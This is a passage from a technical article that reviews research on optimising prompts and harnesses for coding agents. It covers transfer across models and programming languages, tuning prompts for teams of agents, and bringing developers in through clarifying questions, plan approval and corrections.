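Changes to tools and procedures seem to hold up fairly well when the model changes. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026), coding agents rewrote their own harness over many generations and shared what they learned. The best agent resolved 71.0% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0% for the initial agent. Part of that rise may come from the model, because the experiment switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last ten of 30 rounds.

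Weng and colleagues then ran the initial harness and the best evolved one with several other GPT and Claude models. The evolved harness scored higher with every model, both on SWE-bench Verified and on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages. They found that the patches that raised scores mainly changed the workflow and the tools, for example by adding a tool for extracting pieces of code or improving the editing tools. None of the gains came mainly from wording aimed at a particular model.

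A better editing tool would plausibly help any model. But the experiment did not include a harness whose gains came from wording, so it can't show that such gains would have been lost. The baseline was also a very weak initial harness. A harness evolved directly for each new model might have done better, in which case some of the benefit did not transfer. One full search on SWE-bench costs roughly $13,000, so few teams would want to repeat it for every model.

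Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, measured how much of a gain remains when the programming language changes. They ran the same optimisation procedure for eight languages and three models, using 20 tasks per language to improve the harness and 50 held-out tasks to test it. The procedure could change the system prompt, the tools, a list of lessons and the reminders that the harness inserts during a run.

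Much of the benefit came from preventing avoidable mistakes. Agents edited test files, which then clashed with the benchmark's own tests, or submitted code that didn't compile. Code that didn't compile made up 70% of the automatically detectable mistakes in C++ and less than 10% in Go. Results in Python didn't improve with any model, apparently because the models already avoided these mistakes there. GPT-5 mini improved little in any language. It seldom made such mistakes, although it was the weakest of the three models with a standard harness. A rule that prevents one model's mistakes can therefore be useless to another model.

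For the transfer test, Yang and colleagues took harnesses evolved for one language and used them unchanged for another, always with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They report the share of the gain that survived:

```
retention = (score with the borrowed harness − score with the minimal harness)
            / (score with the language's own harness − score with the minimal harness)
```

If the minimal harness resolves 20% of the tasks, the language's own harness 30% and one borrowed from another language 26%, retention is 0.6. Across 20 pairs of languages, average retention was 0.63. The borrowed harness did better than the minimal one in 18 pairs, but matched or beat the language's own harness in only six. Each harness came from a single search, and dividing by a small gain magnifies chance differences, so the average is more reliable than the result for any single pair.

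The worst pair was a JavaScript harness on TypeScript tasks, with a retention of −2.30. At that rate, if TypeScript's own harness gained 4 points, the JavaScript one would lose about 9. JavaScript needs no compilation, so its harness had a rule to run the failing test but none to check that the code compiles. The missing check did no harm in C++, because running a test there builds the project first. TypeScript's test tools often skip the type check, so the agent could see its tests pass and still submit code that the benchmark rejected.

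The researchers also condensed the lessons from all the languages into ten general guidelines without commands or file paths. These recovered the whole gain in Go and JavaScript but only 68% in Java, 65% in C++ and 48% in TypeScript. A team that moves to a new language can start with general rules like these, but it will probably have to add the build and test commands.

### Searching for a prompt that survives rewording

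An optimiser can include the paraphrase test in its search. Wan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Magic Words*, built one called TARE, which scores a prompt by its worst paraphrase:

```
L_S(p, ρ) = max L(p′)   over all prompts p′ within distance ρ of p
```

L is the loss, which for pass-or-fail tasks is the share the model gets wrong, and ρ limits how far a paraphrase may depart from the original. A prompt is sharp if its worst paraphrase scores much worse than the prompt itself. An ordinary optimiser may choose a sharp prompt for its high score, while TARE selects one that is slightly less accurate but keeps its accuracy when reworded.

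In each step, a language model writes three paraphrases of the current prompt, and TARE runs them on a small batch of tasks to find the one that performs worst. Another model call uses that paraphrase's failures to propose an improved prompt. A model then writes three new paraphrases each of the current prompt and the proposal, and TARE keeps the prompt whose worst paraphrase performs better. A variant, ATARE, allows free changes to the tone of a prompt but only slight ones to essential rules, such as the format of the answer.

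Wan and colleagues tested both on three kinds of reasoning puzzle and on school arithmetic, using five models from 2024 or earlier. TARE's prompts scored higher than TextGrad's in 36 of 40 comparisons and tied in the other four. ATARE produced the largest gain, raising Llama 3 8B from 64.5% to 78.5% on puzzles about tracking swapped objects. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 99.0% on the same puzzles with every method.

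None of these tests involved a coding agent. The main results give the accuracy of the final prompts as written, not how much rewording lowered it. They show that searching for stable prompts can produce accurate ones, but they don't directly show that those prompts are more stable. The paraphrases can also be too loose. In an example from the paper, a supposedly slight rewording omits "Think step by step" from the original prompt, which changes the instructions as well as their wording.

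Chance would be a bigger problem with coding agents. Wan and colleagues used batches of three tasks. If an agent solves each task 60% of the time whatever the wording, there is about an 89% chance that three equally good paraphrases won't all get the same score on such a batch. TARE would then try to fix a weakness that doesn't exist. Larger batches would help, but the published settings already require 27 runs per step, or 324 over 12 steps, not counting validation. At 4 million tokens per run, those 324 runs would use about 1.3 billion tokens.

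A coding team can get much of the benefit by running an ordinary search and then testing paraphrases of only the two or three best prompts. Like TARE, this tests rewordings of the standing prompt, so the agent may still be sensitive to how users word their requests.

### When to optimise again and when to start over

A team has good reason to test an optimised prompt again when it gets a new model, a new version of the harness or a series of similar failures. It can run the optimised prompt on recent tasks alongside the short prompt it used before the first search.

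If the short prompt does about as well, the developer should delete the optimised text. It takes up space in every call, somebody has to keep it up to date, and it may contain rules against mistakes that the new model no longer makes. Anthropic made a similar judgement by hand when it removed 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models. Before deleting the text, the developer should save any facts that are still true and hard to find, such as a warning about a slow test suite.

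Another round of optimisation makes sense if the prompt still helps and the new failures have a common cause. For example, a project that has just added TypeScript may need a rule about running the type checker. The new round should include the old tasks as well as the new ones, so that an edit can't improve results on one group by worsening them on the other. However, rejecting an edit after any new failure would be too strict for a coding agent. An agent that solves each of 20 old tasks 90% of the time will solve all 20 in a single pass only about 12% of the time, even if the edit does no harm. Rerunning the failed tasks distinguishes most real damage from chance failures.

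If an optimised prompt names individual tasks, has grown in every round, or scores the same after someone removes half of it, it is better to start a new search from the short prompt than to repair the text. Continuing from the old text tends to preserve its faults, as GEPA's second round did with the three task-specific lessons. Yang and colleagues allowed at most 12 lessons of up to 400 characters each and rejected any that contained a task's name or a repository path. Once the list was full, the optimiser had to merge or drop an old lesson to add a new one. A team could apply the same limits to its own search, then compare the old and new prompts on issues that neither search has used.

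## Writing prompts for several agents that work together

Some developers split coding work among several agents, each with its own prompt, which leaves more prompt text to write, tune and keep up to date. The agents usually run the same language model, so what makes one a planner and another a tester is mainly the prompt.

### How a team divides the work

*Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical team. A planner turns the request into a series of steps, a coder writes the program from that plan, and a tester writes and runs tests. If a test fails, the coder gets the report and tries again until the tests pass or the budget runs out.

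Other teams have a manager. *MAS-PromptBench* (Bai and Shi, 2026) includes the prompts for one such team, which works on SWE-bench tasks. The manager delegates to a navigator that searches the repository, a patcher that edits files and a tester that runs checks. These workers can't communicate with each other, and each sees only the manager's current message. With the Django username bug, the patcher would know about the second faulty line only if the manager mentioned it.

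Agents can also discuss a task. Each one produces an answer, reads the others' answers and revises its own. A program then takes the majority answer or, for code, the version that does best on tests.

#### A misread requirement

*CodeCoR* (Pan, Zhang and Liu, 2025) shows how a team of agents can pass on a mistake. The user wants a function that removes duplicates from a list and keeps the remaining items in their original order. The first agent restates the task for the others but leaves out the requirement about order. The coder then uses Python's `set()`, which removes duplicates but doesn't preserve order, and the tester checks only that no duplicates remain. Given the list 3, 1, 3, 2, the function should return 3, 1, 2, but it could return 1, 2, 3 and still pass every test.

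A single agent can misread a request too, but the user's sentence stays in its prompt, so the agent may notice the mistake later. In this team, the coder and the tester rely on the same faulty summary, so their agreement isn't evidence that the code does what the user wanted.

In CodeCoR, each agent produces several candidates and discards the weak ones before the next agent sees them. A language model checks each restatement of the task for clarity, relevance, conciseness and sufficient context. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the system solved 86.6% of HumanEval's short Python tasks, compared with 77.4% without the filtering. On DevEval, where the code has to fit into an existing project, it solved only 8.9% of tasks with GPT-4o-mini, but the best of seven alternatives solved 5.7%.

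The filter might still miss the mistake in the example, because a restatement can be clear, relevant and concise without mentioning the order. CodeCoR's tester also works from the restatements that pass the filter. Giving the tester the user's original words would guard against the mistake more directly.

#### Rewording a team's request

Lyu and colleagues tested whether the wording of a request affects three such teams. PairCoder, one of the three, wrote correct code when asked to "return the n-th Fibonacci number" but mishandled an edge case when asked to "give back the n-th number in the Fibonacci sequence."

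For each problem a team had solved, a program kept rewording the description until the team failed ten times out of ten or the budget ran out. The teams failed on 7.9% to 83.3% of these problems, depending on the setup. The researchers checked 500 of the rewordings by hand and found that 99.2% kept the original meaning. The failure rates are worst-case figures, since the program was searching for wordings that cause failure. A single agent would also fail on some problems in such a search.

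Lyu and colleagues traced 75.3% of the failures to the step between planner and coder. The plans were often sound but lacked detail, and the coder misread them or skipped an edge case. The researchers then gave the teams several phrasings of each request and added a monitor agent that explains the plan to the coder and checks the code against it. This repaired 40.0% to 88.9% of the failures. Some of these failures might have disappeared if the teams had simply tried again, but a new search for failures also found up to 85.7% fewer in the modified teams.

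### The argument for tuning prompts together

*Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026) points out that a better prompt for one agent may not improve the final result, because that agent's output is part of the next agent's input. Suppose a developer improves a planner's prompt so that its plans become shorter and clearer. If the coder's prompt tells it to follow the plan literally, the coder will now leave out edge cases that the longer plans used to mention, and the final code will be worse.

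Tuning the agents' prompts together is difficult for two reasons. With ten candidate prompts for each of five agents, there are 100,000 possible combinations. And when the final program fails its tests, it's unclear from the score which agent's prompt to change.

#### MAPRO

Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *MAPRO*, give every candidate prompt a score from 0 to 1, and also score every hand-off between two prompts. The quality of a team is the product of all these scores:

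```
quality = (product of the agent scores) × (product of the hand-off scores)
```

The invented scores below are for a planner and a coder with two candidate prompts each.

| Planner's prompt | Coder's prompt | Planner score | Coder score | Hand-off score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short plans | Follow the plan literally | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Short plans | Question the plan | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
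| Detailed plans | Follow the plan literally | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Detailed plans | Question the plan | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

Choosing each prompt by its own score gives the first row, which is the worst team of the four. MAPRO would choose the third.

MAPRO avoids comparing every possible team by working backwards through the agents. For each prompt an agent could have, it keeps only the best choice of prompts for the agents that follow. A chain of five agents with ten prompts each needs 50 agent scores and 400 hand-off scores. A language model estimates the scores from examples of good and bad prompts. MAPRO then runs the chosen team on training tasks, has each agent criticise the agents before it, makes small edits to the prompts and repeats the process until the results stop improving.

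The table shows results on self-contained programming problems with Claude Haiku 3.5. TPE is the better of two other optimisers that the researchers applied to the same chain.

| Agents and prompts | HumanEval-ET | MBPP-Plus | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, original prompt | 69.4% | 70.9% | 20.4% |
| One agent, EvoPrompt | 75.6% | 74.0% | 22.2% |
| Chain, original prompts | 71.9% | 74.3% | 28.9% |
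| Chain, TPE | 75.0% | 75.2% | 29.9% |
| Chain, MAPRO | 80.2% | 76.5% | 31.5% |
| Debate, original prompts | 72.2% | 73.0% | 36.8% |
| Debate, MAPRO | 77.1% | 74.6% | 39.0% |

MAPRO's prompts did best within each arrangement, but the gains are modest. The HumanEval-ET scores are consistent with a test set of 64 tasks, so the chain's 8.3-point gain would amount to about five more tasks solved. On CodeContest, switching from a chain to a debate helped far more than any optimiser did. *MAPRO* concludes that the arrangement of agents affects accuracy more than their prompts do.

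The results also can't show that scoring the hand-offs caused the gains, because the experiment didn't test MAPRO without those scores. In one printed example, the optimised prompt includes an instruction for a programmer agent to write a single function named `solution`. An instruction like that could raise the score of an agent working alone.

#### Better prompts or more agents

*Multi-Agent Design* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compared improving an agent's prompt with adding more agents. On mathematics problems, one Gemini 1.5 Pro agent with an optimised prompt was more accurate, for the same number of tokens, than agents that had ordinary prompts and voted, debated or revised their answers. Adding more agents helped more once the prompt was good.

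The MASS method first tunes the prompts within small groups of agents, then searches for a good arrangement of the groups, and then tunes all the prompts together. On average over eight benchmarks, the first stage scored about 6 points more than an optimised single agent, the second added about 3 points and the third about 2. On MBPP, the finished system solved 86.5% of the tasks, compared with 68.3% for a plain agent, 68.7% for an ordinary debate between agents and 63.7% for an agent that repeatedly revised its own answers.

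The last 2 points are the closest the study comes to estimating what joint tuning adds to separate tuning. But the final stage was also an extra round of optimisation, so another round of separate tuning might have added as much.

Two other methods combine separate and joint tuning. *Optimas* (2025) describes a method that tunes each part of a system by a local score and keeps that score in line with the whole system's results. It reports an average improvement of 11.92% over strong alternatives. In *CEPO* (2026), all the agents share one prompt for coordination, and each also has a prompt for its own work.

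### Nine tasks and five arrangements

Bai and Shi tested whether optimisation helps teams in general. They used nine benchmarks, three each for reasoning, coding and tool calling, and the small model Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning mode off. Their main optimiser was a version of GEPA that revises one agent's prompt at a time, using feedback on the whole team's result. The table shows average scores across the benchmarks.

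| Arrangement | How the agents work | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent does everything | 49.9% | 54.1% | +4.2 |
| Independent | Agents work separately, then vote | 58.3% | 57.8% | −0.5 |
| Sequential | Each agent passes its output to the next | 58.4% | 58.9% | +0.5 |
| Centralised | A coordinator assigns subtasks and combines the results | 56.2% | 57.8% | +1.6 |
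| Decentralised | All agents exchange messages once, then a program selects an answer | 59.0% | 61.3% | +2.3 |

The single agent gained the most, but it started lowest, and even after optimisation it scored lower than every team did with its original prompts.

The differences between the gains are uncertain because, judging by the scores, each benchmark's test set appears to have only 25 to 100 tasks. If a fifth of the tasks change outcome between two runs, each average gain has a standard error of about 2 points. The single agent's gain of 4.2 points would then be barely distinguishable from zero, and its lead over the teams could be due to chance.

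#### What happened on code

The three coding benchmarks gave very different results.

| Benchmark | Single | Independent | Sequential | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 52 → 66% | 74 → 78% | 82 → 84% | 70 → 84% | 86 → 86% |
| LiveCodeBench | 12 → 12% | 14 → 18% | 16 → 16% | 16 → 16% | 18 → 18% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.3 → 30.0% | 36.7 → 33.3% | 33.3 → 26.7% | 30.0 → 33.3% | 36.7 → 36.7% |

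Scores on APPS, a set of self-contained programming problems, improved in four of the five arrangements. If the test set had 50 problems, which would fit the scores, the 14-point gains correspond to seven problems each. Bai and Shi also tried APPS with teams built in other software frameworks, where the average gain was 10 points, the largest among the nine benchmarks.

Scores did not improve on SWE-bench Verified, the only one of the three benchmarks that requires changes to a repository. Each score comes from 30 tasks, so a change of 3.3 points is one task, and the largest drop was two tasks. Across all five arrangements, the agents resolved 51 of 150 attempts before optimisation and 48 after. Identical runs can differ by more than that, so the result doesn't rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm.

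The optimised SWE-bench prompts no longer keep the agents' roles apart. The manager's new prompt still contains an instruction to delegate work, but its list of tools no longer includes the delegation tools. The navigator's new prompt lists tools for writing files and running commands, and it omits the earlier line that forbade editing. The experiment was supposed to keep each agent's tools fixed, so either the old lists or the new ones must be wrong.

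Bai and Shi adopted new prompts only if they led to at least one more success than the old ones on 25 validation tasks. This rule can let through a bad prompt. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the prompts adopted for the independent team lowered accuracy from 76% to 60%.

#### Larger teams and stricter messages

On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, and LiveCodeBench, the average gain shrank as teams grew, from 2.4 points with two agents to 0.6 with four, −0.9 with eight and −2.1 with ten. Much of the decline came from the centralised team on HotpotQA, which went from a 5-point gain to a 12-point loss. Without that team, the averages were 2.0, 2.0, 0.3 and −0.7. On LiveCodeBench, the average change stayed between −0.5 and +1 point for teams of two to eight, so the trend is weak evidence about code.

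The researchers also compared free-text messages between agents with messages in a fixed format, using GEPA and a second optimiser, MIPRO. Teams with the fixed format gained 4.3 points with GEPA and 6.3 with MIPRO, while teams with free text gained 1.6 and 0.1. But the fixed-format teams started about 3 points lower. They scored slightly below the free-text teams after optimisation with GEPA (22.1% against 22.8%) and above them after optimisation with MIPRO (24.1% against 21.3%).

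### A study that found no interaction

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, tested directly whether agents' prompts depend on one another. They built teams of two, in which the first agent's output goes to the second. The analysis splits each score into parts:

```
score = average + effect of prompt A + effect of prompt B + effect of the pair + chance
```

If prompts need joint tuning, some pairs should do better or worse than the two prompts' separate effects predict. In each of six experiments, Zhang and colleagues combined ten prompts for the first agent with ten for the second and ran all 100 pairs on 30 questions, for 18,000 evaluations in total. The effect of the pairing beyond the separate effects was never statistically significant, and no p-value was below 0.52.

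By a rough calculation for pass-or-fail tasks, a single experiment of this size would usually detect pair effects of 4 to 5 points but would miss effects of about 2 points more than 80% of the time. The joint stage in *Multi-Agent Design* added roughly 2 points. But if 3,000 evaluations don't reveal a good pair, an optimiser with a few hundred runs could hardly find one.

The same study ran optimisers 144 times on single agents, testing each combination of six methods, four non-coding tasks and two models three times. With Claude Haiku, 49% of the optimised prompts scored below the original prompt, about what chance would produce if optimisation had no effect. On one task, however, all six methods helped, by up to 6.8 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that optimisation works when a task rewards an output format that the model can produce but doesn't use by default.

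That explanation fits some of the gains in the other studies. MAPRO's instruction to write a function named `solution` is a rule about format. For HotpotQA, where only exact answers count, the optimised prompt that Bai and Shi print includes an instruction to give full official names.

### Why the two sides disagree

The studies measured different things. MAPRO and MASS raised the scores of whole teams, which can happen even if the agents' prompts don't interact, because improving each agent separately also improves the team. The *Coin Flip* experiments isolated the interaction between prompts, but they used simpler teams, and only one of their tasks, MBPP, involved code. Zhang and colleagues list conditions under which prompts might interact: feedback loops, shared state, three or more agents, and hand-offs of code or structured data. A team with a planner, a coder and a tester can easily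 meet all of these.

Structured hand-offs can fail if an optimiser changes the instructions for their format. In *Control-Data Flow Separation*, Zhang, Murtaza and colleagues (2026) optimised the prompts of a team of agents that reviews scientific papers. A program uses the leader's output to choose which worker to call next. The optimiser TextGrad damaged the instructions for that output, and the team's score fell from 31.0% to zero because the program could no longer use what the agents produced. When the researchers prevented the optimiser from changing the format, the score rose to 44.4%. A coding team can protect its format in the same way without any joint search over prompts.

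Settling the question for coding would require tuning a planner prompt and a coder prompt separately, tuning another pair together with the same number of runs, and then testing planner prompts from one pair with coder prompts from the other. The invented results below illustrate an interaction, in which the effect of one prompt depends on the other.

| | Coder tuned separately | Coder tuned with the planner |
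|---|---|---|
| **Planner tuned separately** | 50% | 51% |
| **Planner tuned with the coder** | 51% | 56% |

If the prompts did not interact, the last cell would be 52%, so the other 4 points come from how well the two prompts match. The team should include a tester that can send code back, and the tasks should be repository issues that neither search has used.

Such an experiment would need about 10,600 runs, even at the lower of the two rates of variation between identical runs (15.2% of tasks). At that rate, detecting a 3-point interaction takes about 2,650 runs in each of the four cells, or five to six runs on each of 500 tasks. The experimenters should also repeat the searches, since one search may succeed by luck.

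### One agent or several

A developer who mainly wants stable behaviour should start with one agent. It has one prompt to maintain and never works from another agent's summary of the request. On SWE-bench Verified, Bai and Shi's agent teams with their original prompts resolved between one task fewer and one task more than the single agent. The teams did much better on APPS, where the programs are short and self-contained.

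Running several copies of an agent and taking a majority vote can make the result more sensitive to wording. Suppose each copy has a 60% chance of solving a task with one wording and a 40% chance with another, and all the failed copies make the same mistake. With three independent copies, the majority is right 64.8% of the time with the first wording and 35.2% with the second, so the gap grows from 20 points to about 30. If reliable tests instead pick out a correct solution whenever there is one, the chances of success are 93.6% and 78.4%, and the gap shrinks to about 15 points. Running several copies therefore makes more sense when the project has good tests.

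The best second agent to add is a tester that gets the user's original request and writes its tests before it sees the plan or the code. In the duplicates example, this tester could have caught the wrong order. But if the user had never mentioned the order, neither agent could have known it mattered without asking.

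## Bringing people into the agent's work

When a request leaves out a decision that neither the code nor another agent can supply, a person has to supply it. A developer can do so by answering the agent's questions, approving its plan, correcting it as it works, or joining a discussion among several agents.

| What the person does | Prompt problem it could fix | Cost in attention |
|---|---|---|
| Answers questions | Missing facts that the agent notices | A few interruptions per task |
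| Approves a plan | A misread request, or a wrong choice between reasonable solutions | Several minutes of reading before any code exists |
| Corrects the agent during the work | Misreadings and ignored instructions that show in the output | Watching the run or checking each result |
| Joins a discussion among agents | Facts that one agent left out of its summary for the others | Reading every agent's messages |

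In the Sphinx glossary bug, for example, the user wants MySQL and mysql to remain two terms. The agent could ask whether to keep both, or the user could read "merge the two entries" in the agent's plan and reject it. Without either step, the user may notice the merge only in the finished patch.

### Whether agents notice that something is missing

An agent asks a useful question only if it recognises that it lacks information. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o shortened each task description, often dropping code snippets and error messages. The agent got either the full or the shortened version and could question a simulated user, a language model that had the full text. Ideally, the agent would ask questions only when it had the shortened version.

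The researchers tried three instructions. The neutral one allowed questions if anything was unclear, the moderate one required the agent to check that it had all the information it needed, and the strong one described questions as critical to success. The table shows how often each model made the right choice. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% |
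| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 57% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Qwen 3 Coder never asked any questions. With the neutral instruction, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to ask questions for 81% of the shortened descriptions. The moderate instruction cut that to 9%, but the model asked needless questions for 24% of the full descriptions. DeepSeek-V2 did worse the more the instruction encouraged questions. How often an agent asks questions is therefore also sensitive to its prompt, and an instruction that helps one model can make another perform worse.

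The experiment counted only questions in the first three turns, but many gaps in a task's requirements appear later. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks, half of them coding tasks based on SWE-Bench Pro and half database queries. Each task has three to five missing, ambiguous or contradictory requirements, and an agent discovers most of them only while it works. Four models solved 67% to 85% of the coding tasks in at least one of three attempts when they were given all the information, but only 1% to 9% when they had to ask for what was missing.

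The models asked about only 24% to 36% of the gaps in the coding tasks. Trinh and colleagues designed the tasks so that an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with a 35% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four only about 1.5% of the time. In ordinary work a partial answer often helps, so the collapse overstates what a typical user would lose.

The same team tested commercial harnesses in *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026). With default settings, Codex running GPT-5.5 solved 7% of the tasks and Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3%. With new instructions and an additional tool for asking questions, Codex reached 53% but Claude Code only 15%. Codex responded most to an order that it "MUST ask". Claude Code responded more to a rule against inferring answers from existing code, which hardly affected Codex.

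That rule would annoy users in most projects, where they expect the agent to look things up before asking. Every task in the benchmark is missing information, so the results don't measure how many needless questions these instructions would cause on clear requests. A team that wants its agent to ask questions would need to test the instruction on its own model and harness, with both complete and incomplete requests.

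### Whether the answers restore the lost success

In another experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the models to ask questions. All six models resolved significantly more of the shortened tasks when they asked than when they couldn't, but significantly fewer than with the full description. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its usual resolution rate, while DeepSeek-V2 reached 59% and Llama 3.1 reached 54%.

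Asking more questions did not necessarily help. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six questions per task and Claude Sonnet 4 roughly four, yet they obtained a similar amount of information. The two Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only for what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that a user wouldn't know.

The simulated user also knew which files needed changes, which gave it an unrealistic advantage. Claude Sonnet 3.5 resolved 59.5% of the tasks where it obtained those file locations and 37.9% of the others. But it obtained them on only 9% of tasks, so they can account for about two percentage points of its overall resolution rate.

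In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) divided the work between two agents. One edits the code, while the other follows the record of the work and looks for missing information. They tested this design with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a version of SWE-bench Verified with incomplete descriptions. The table combines their main results with two baselines from the blog article *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026).

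| Description | Agent | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | No questions | 70.4% |
| Incomplete | No questions | 54.8% |
| Incomplete | One agent that can ask | 61.2% |
| Incomplete | Separate agent to look for gaps | 69.4% |

The two-agent version recovered nearly all the lost success. The remaining one-point deficit amounts to five tasks, which is within the usual variation between identical runs. Its 8.2-point lead over the single agent is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

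The article's other figures show that the agent chose well when to ask. It asked questions on 344 tasks, averaging three per task, and resolved 66.0% of them, compared with 44.5% without questions. On the other 156 tasks, it resolved 120, and the agent that couldn't ask resolved 121. Kimi K2.6 also reached 69.4% with this design, but it asked questions on 87% of the tasks and averaged 8.7 questions, so a real user would have had to answer many more.

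Edwards and Schuster's design may work less well elsewhere. *CONTRA* (2026), which presents a competing method, reports that the design often failed to ask necessary questions on another benchmark, ClarifyCodeBench. The CONTRA method did better there with each of four models when every method could ask at most five questions.

*Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) also uses the 500 Verified tasks, but each one starts with a short opening message that lacks key details. A simulated user with an assigned personality knows the original issue but cannot see the code, the solution or the tests. The paper compares three versions of the OpenHands agent, all with the same tools, and tests each with four models.

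The standard version resolved 32.9% of the tasks on average. A version prompted to ask questions, adapted from *Ambig-SWE*, resolved 44.1%. King and Flanigan's own version resolved 46.9% and cost less per task than the standard version ($0.38 against $0.48). It lists the facts it needs, such as the expected behaviour, marks the unknown ones, and fills them in by talking to the user. These differences come from the standing instructions, so a prompt that gets an agent to ask questions can help more than most of the prompt changes that optimisers find.

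A model that programmed well did not necessarily ask good questions. GPT-5 scored 13 points higher than GPT-5 mini in the standard version, but the two scored about the same in King and Flanigan's version (58.0% and 58.8%). GPT-5 sometimes asked unnecessary questions or failed to follow up on a missing detail.

All three experiments concern missing information, so they don't show whether questions would also narrow the gap between two phrasings that contain the same facts.

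### How far a simulated user can stand in for a person

The simulated users in these experiments had the full issue text and answered at once. A real user may have left out a detail because nobody had decided it yet, or may be in a meeting when the agent asks.

Two studies compared simulated users directly with people, but on customer-service tasks rather than coding. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users, played by language models, with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information up front and objected less often when something went wrong. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user. Compared with people, simulated users made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately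 difficult ones.

A 9-point variation is larger than the gap between Edwards and Schuster's two designs. Their comparison is still informative if they tested both designs with the same simulated user, but the 69.4% is a poor predictor of how well the agent would do with real developers.

Records of real sessions could make the simulations more realistic. The benchmark SWE-Together replays a developer's messages in their original order, but a message may not fit if the new agent has done something different. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) instead generates replies from the developer's goals and criteria, so the simulated user can respond to what the new agent did. Neither method can recover a preference the developer never expressed in the session.

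### Approving a plan before the agent edits

Claude Code and Codex both have a plan mode, in which the agent reads the repository and describes its intended changes before making any. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes a plan as a detailed prompt derived from the user's request. A person who corrects the plan is therefore correcting the prompt, and can fix a misreading in one line of text before it leads to changes across several files.

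The software company Atlassian tried plan approval with HULA, a system Takerngsaksiri and colleagues presented in 2025. According to *AppLooper* (2026), engineers refine HULA's plans, review its code and guide its agents from stage to stage. Felder and colleagues report that engineers approved 82% of the plans it generated. We can't tell from the approval rate alone whether the plans were good or the engineers didn't read them closely.

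Felder and colleagues' interviews with ten software practitioners give reason to doubt that people review an agent's plans carefully. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or approved plans with little scrutiny, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said that constant confirmation requests had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter". Another skipped a section of a plan and later lost 30 minutes during a deployment because of it.

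#### An experiment with 16 developers

Felder and colleagues then asked 16 developers to plan two new features for Karakeep, a bookmark manager they didn't know. Each developer planned one feature in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex and the other in Waypoint, an editor that highlights the agent's assumptions and decisions and lets the developer comment on each one. The agents carried out all 32 plans without further help, and the researchers added 16 runs without a plan.

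All 48 runs passed every test of the required behaviour. The feature descriptions were clear and complete, so the developers had little information to add. The tests were also lenient, and one implementation passed them all even though the agent had left out the planned web and mobile changes.

The plans did let the developers add decisions of their own, such as keeping deleted bookmarks for 30 days. The researchers checked whether the code followed 51 of these additions from the approved plans. Agents followed 31 of 33 with Waypoint and 11 of 18 with the ordinary plan modes, where most of the omissions concerned promised tests and checks. Approving a plan therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will carry out all of it. The additions differed between the two conditions, so the figures don't prove that Waypoint made agents more likely to follow the plans.

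Developers spent an average of 18.0 minutes reviewing and revising a plan with Waypoint, compared with 8.2 minutes in ordinary plan mode. After using Waypoint, they were more willing to let the agent proceed alone, but they scored no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan. A better review screen may therefore increase developers' confidence more than their understanding of the code and the plan.

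Approving a poor plan can also do harm. Felder and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues, who analyzed 16,991 agent trajectories and found that suitable plans raised success but poor plans did worse than no plan. For the two-line Django repair, reading the finished patch is quicker than reading a plan. Approving a plan makes more sense for a large change with several reasonable designs. Of the 16 developers, 14 said Waypoint made them more confident about large or risky changes.

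### Correcting the agent during the work

In practice, developers mostly get involved by correcting the agent. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories whose developers had agreed to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts, while the agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

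A language model classified corrections, rejections and reports that something doesn't work as pushback. Pushback doesn't mean that half the sessions failed, since a model rated 87.5% of them at 50 or more out of 100 for success. The most common type of user kept a stable goal but corrected many details. The volunteers were early adopters of a logging tool, so other developers may behave differently.

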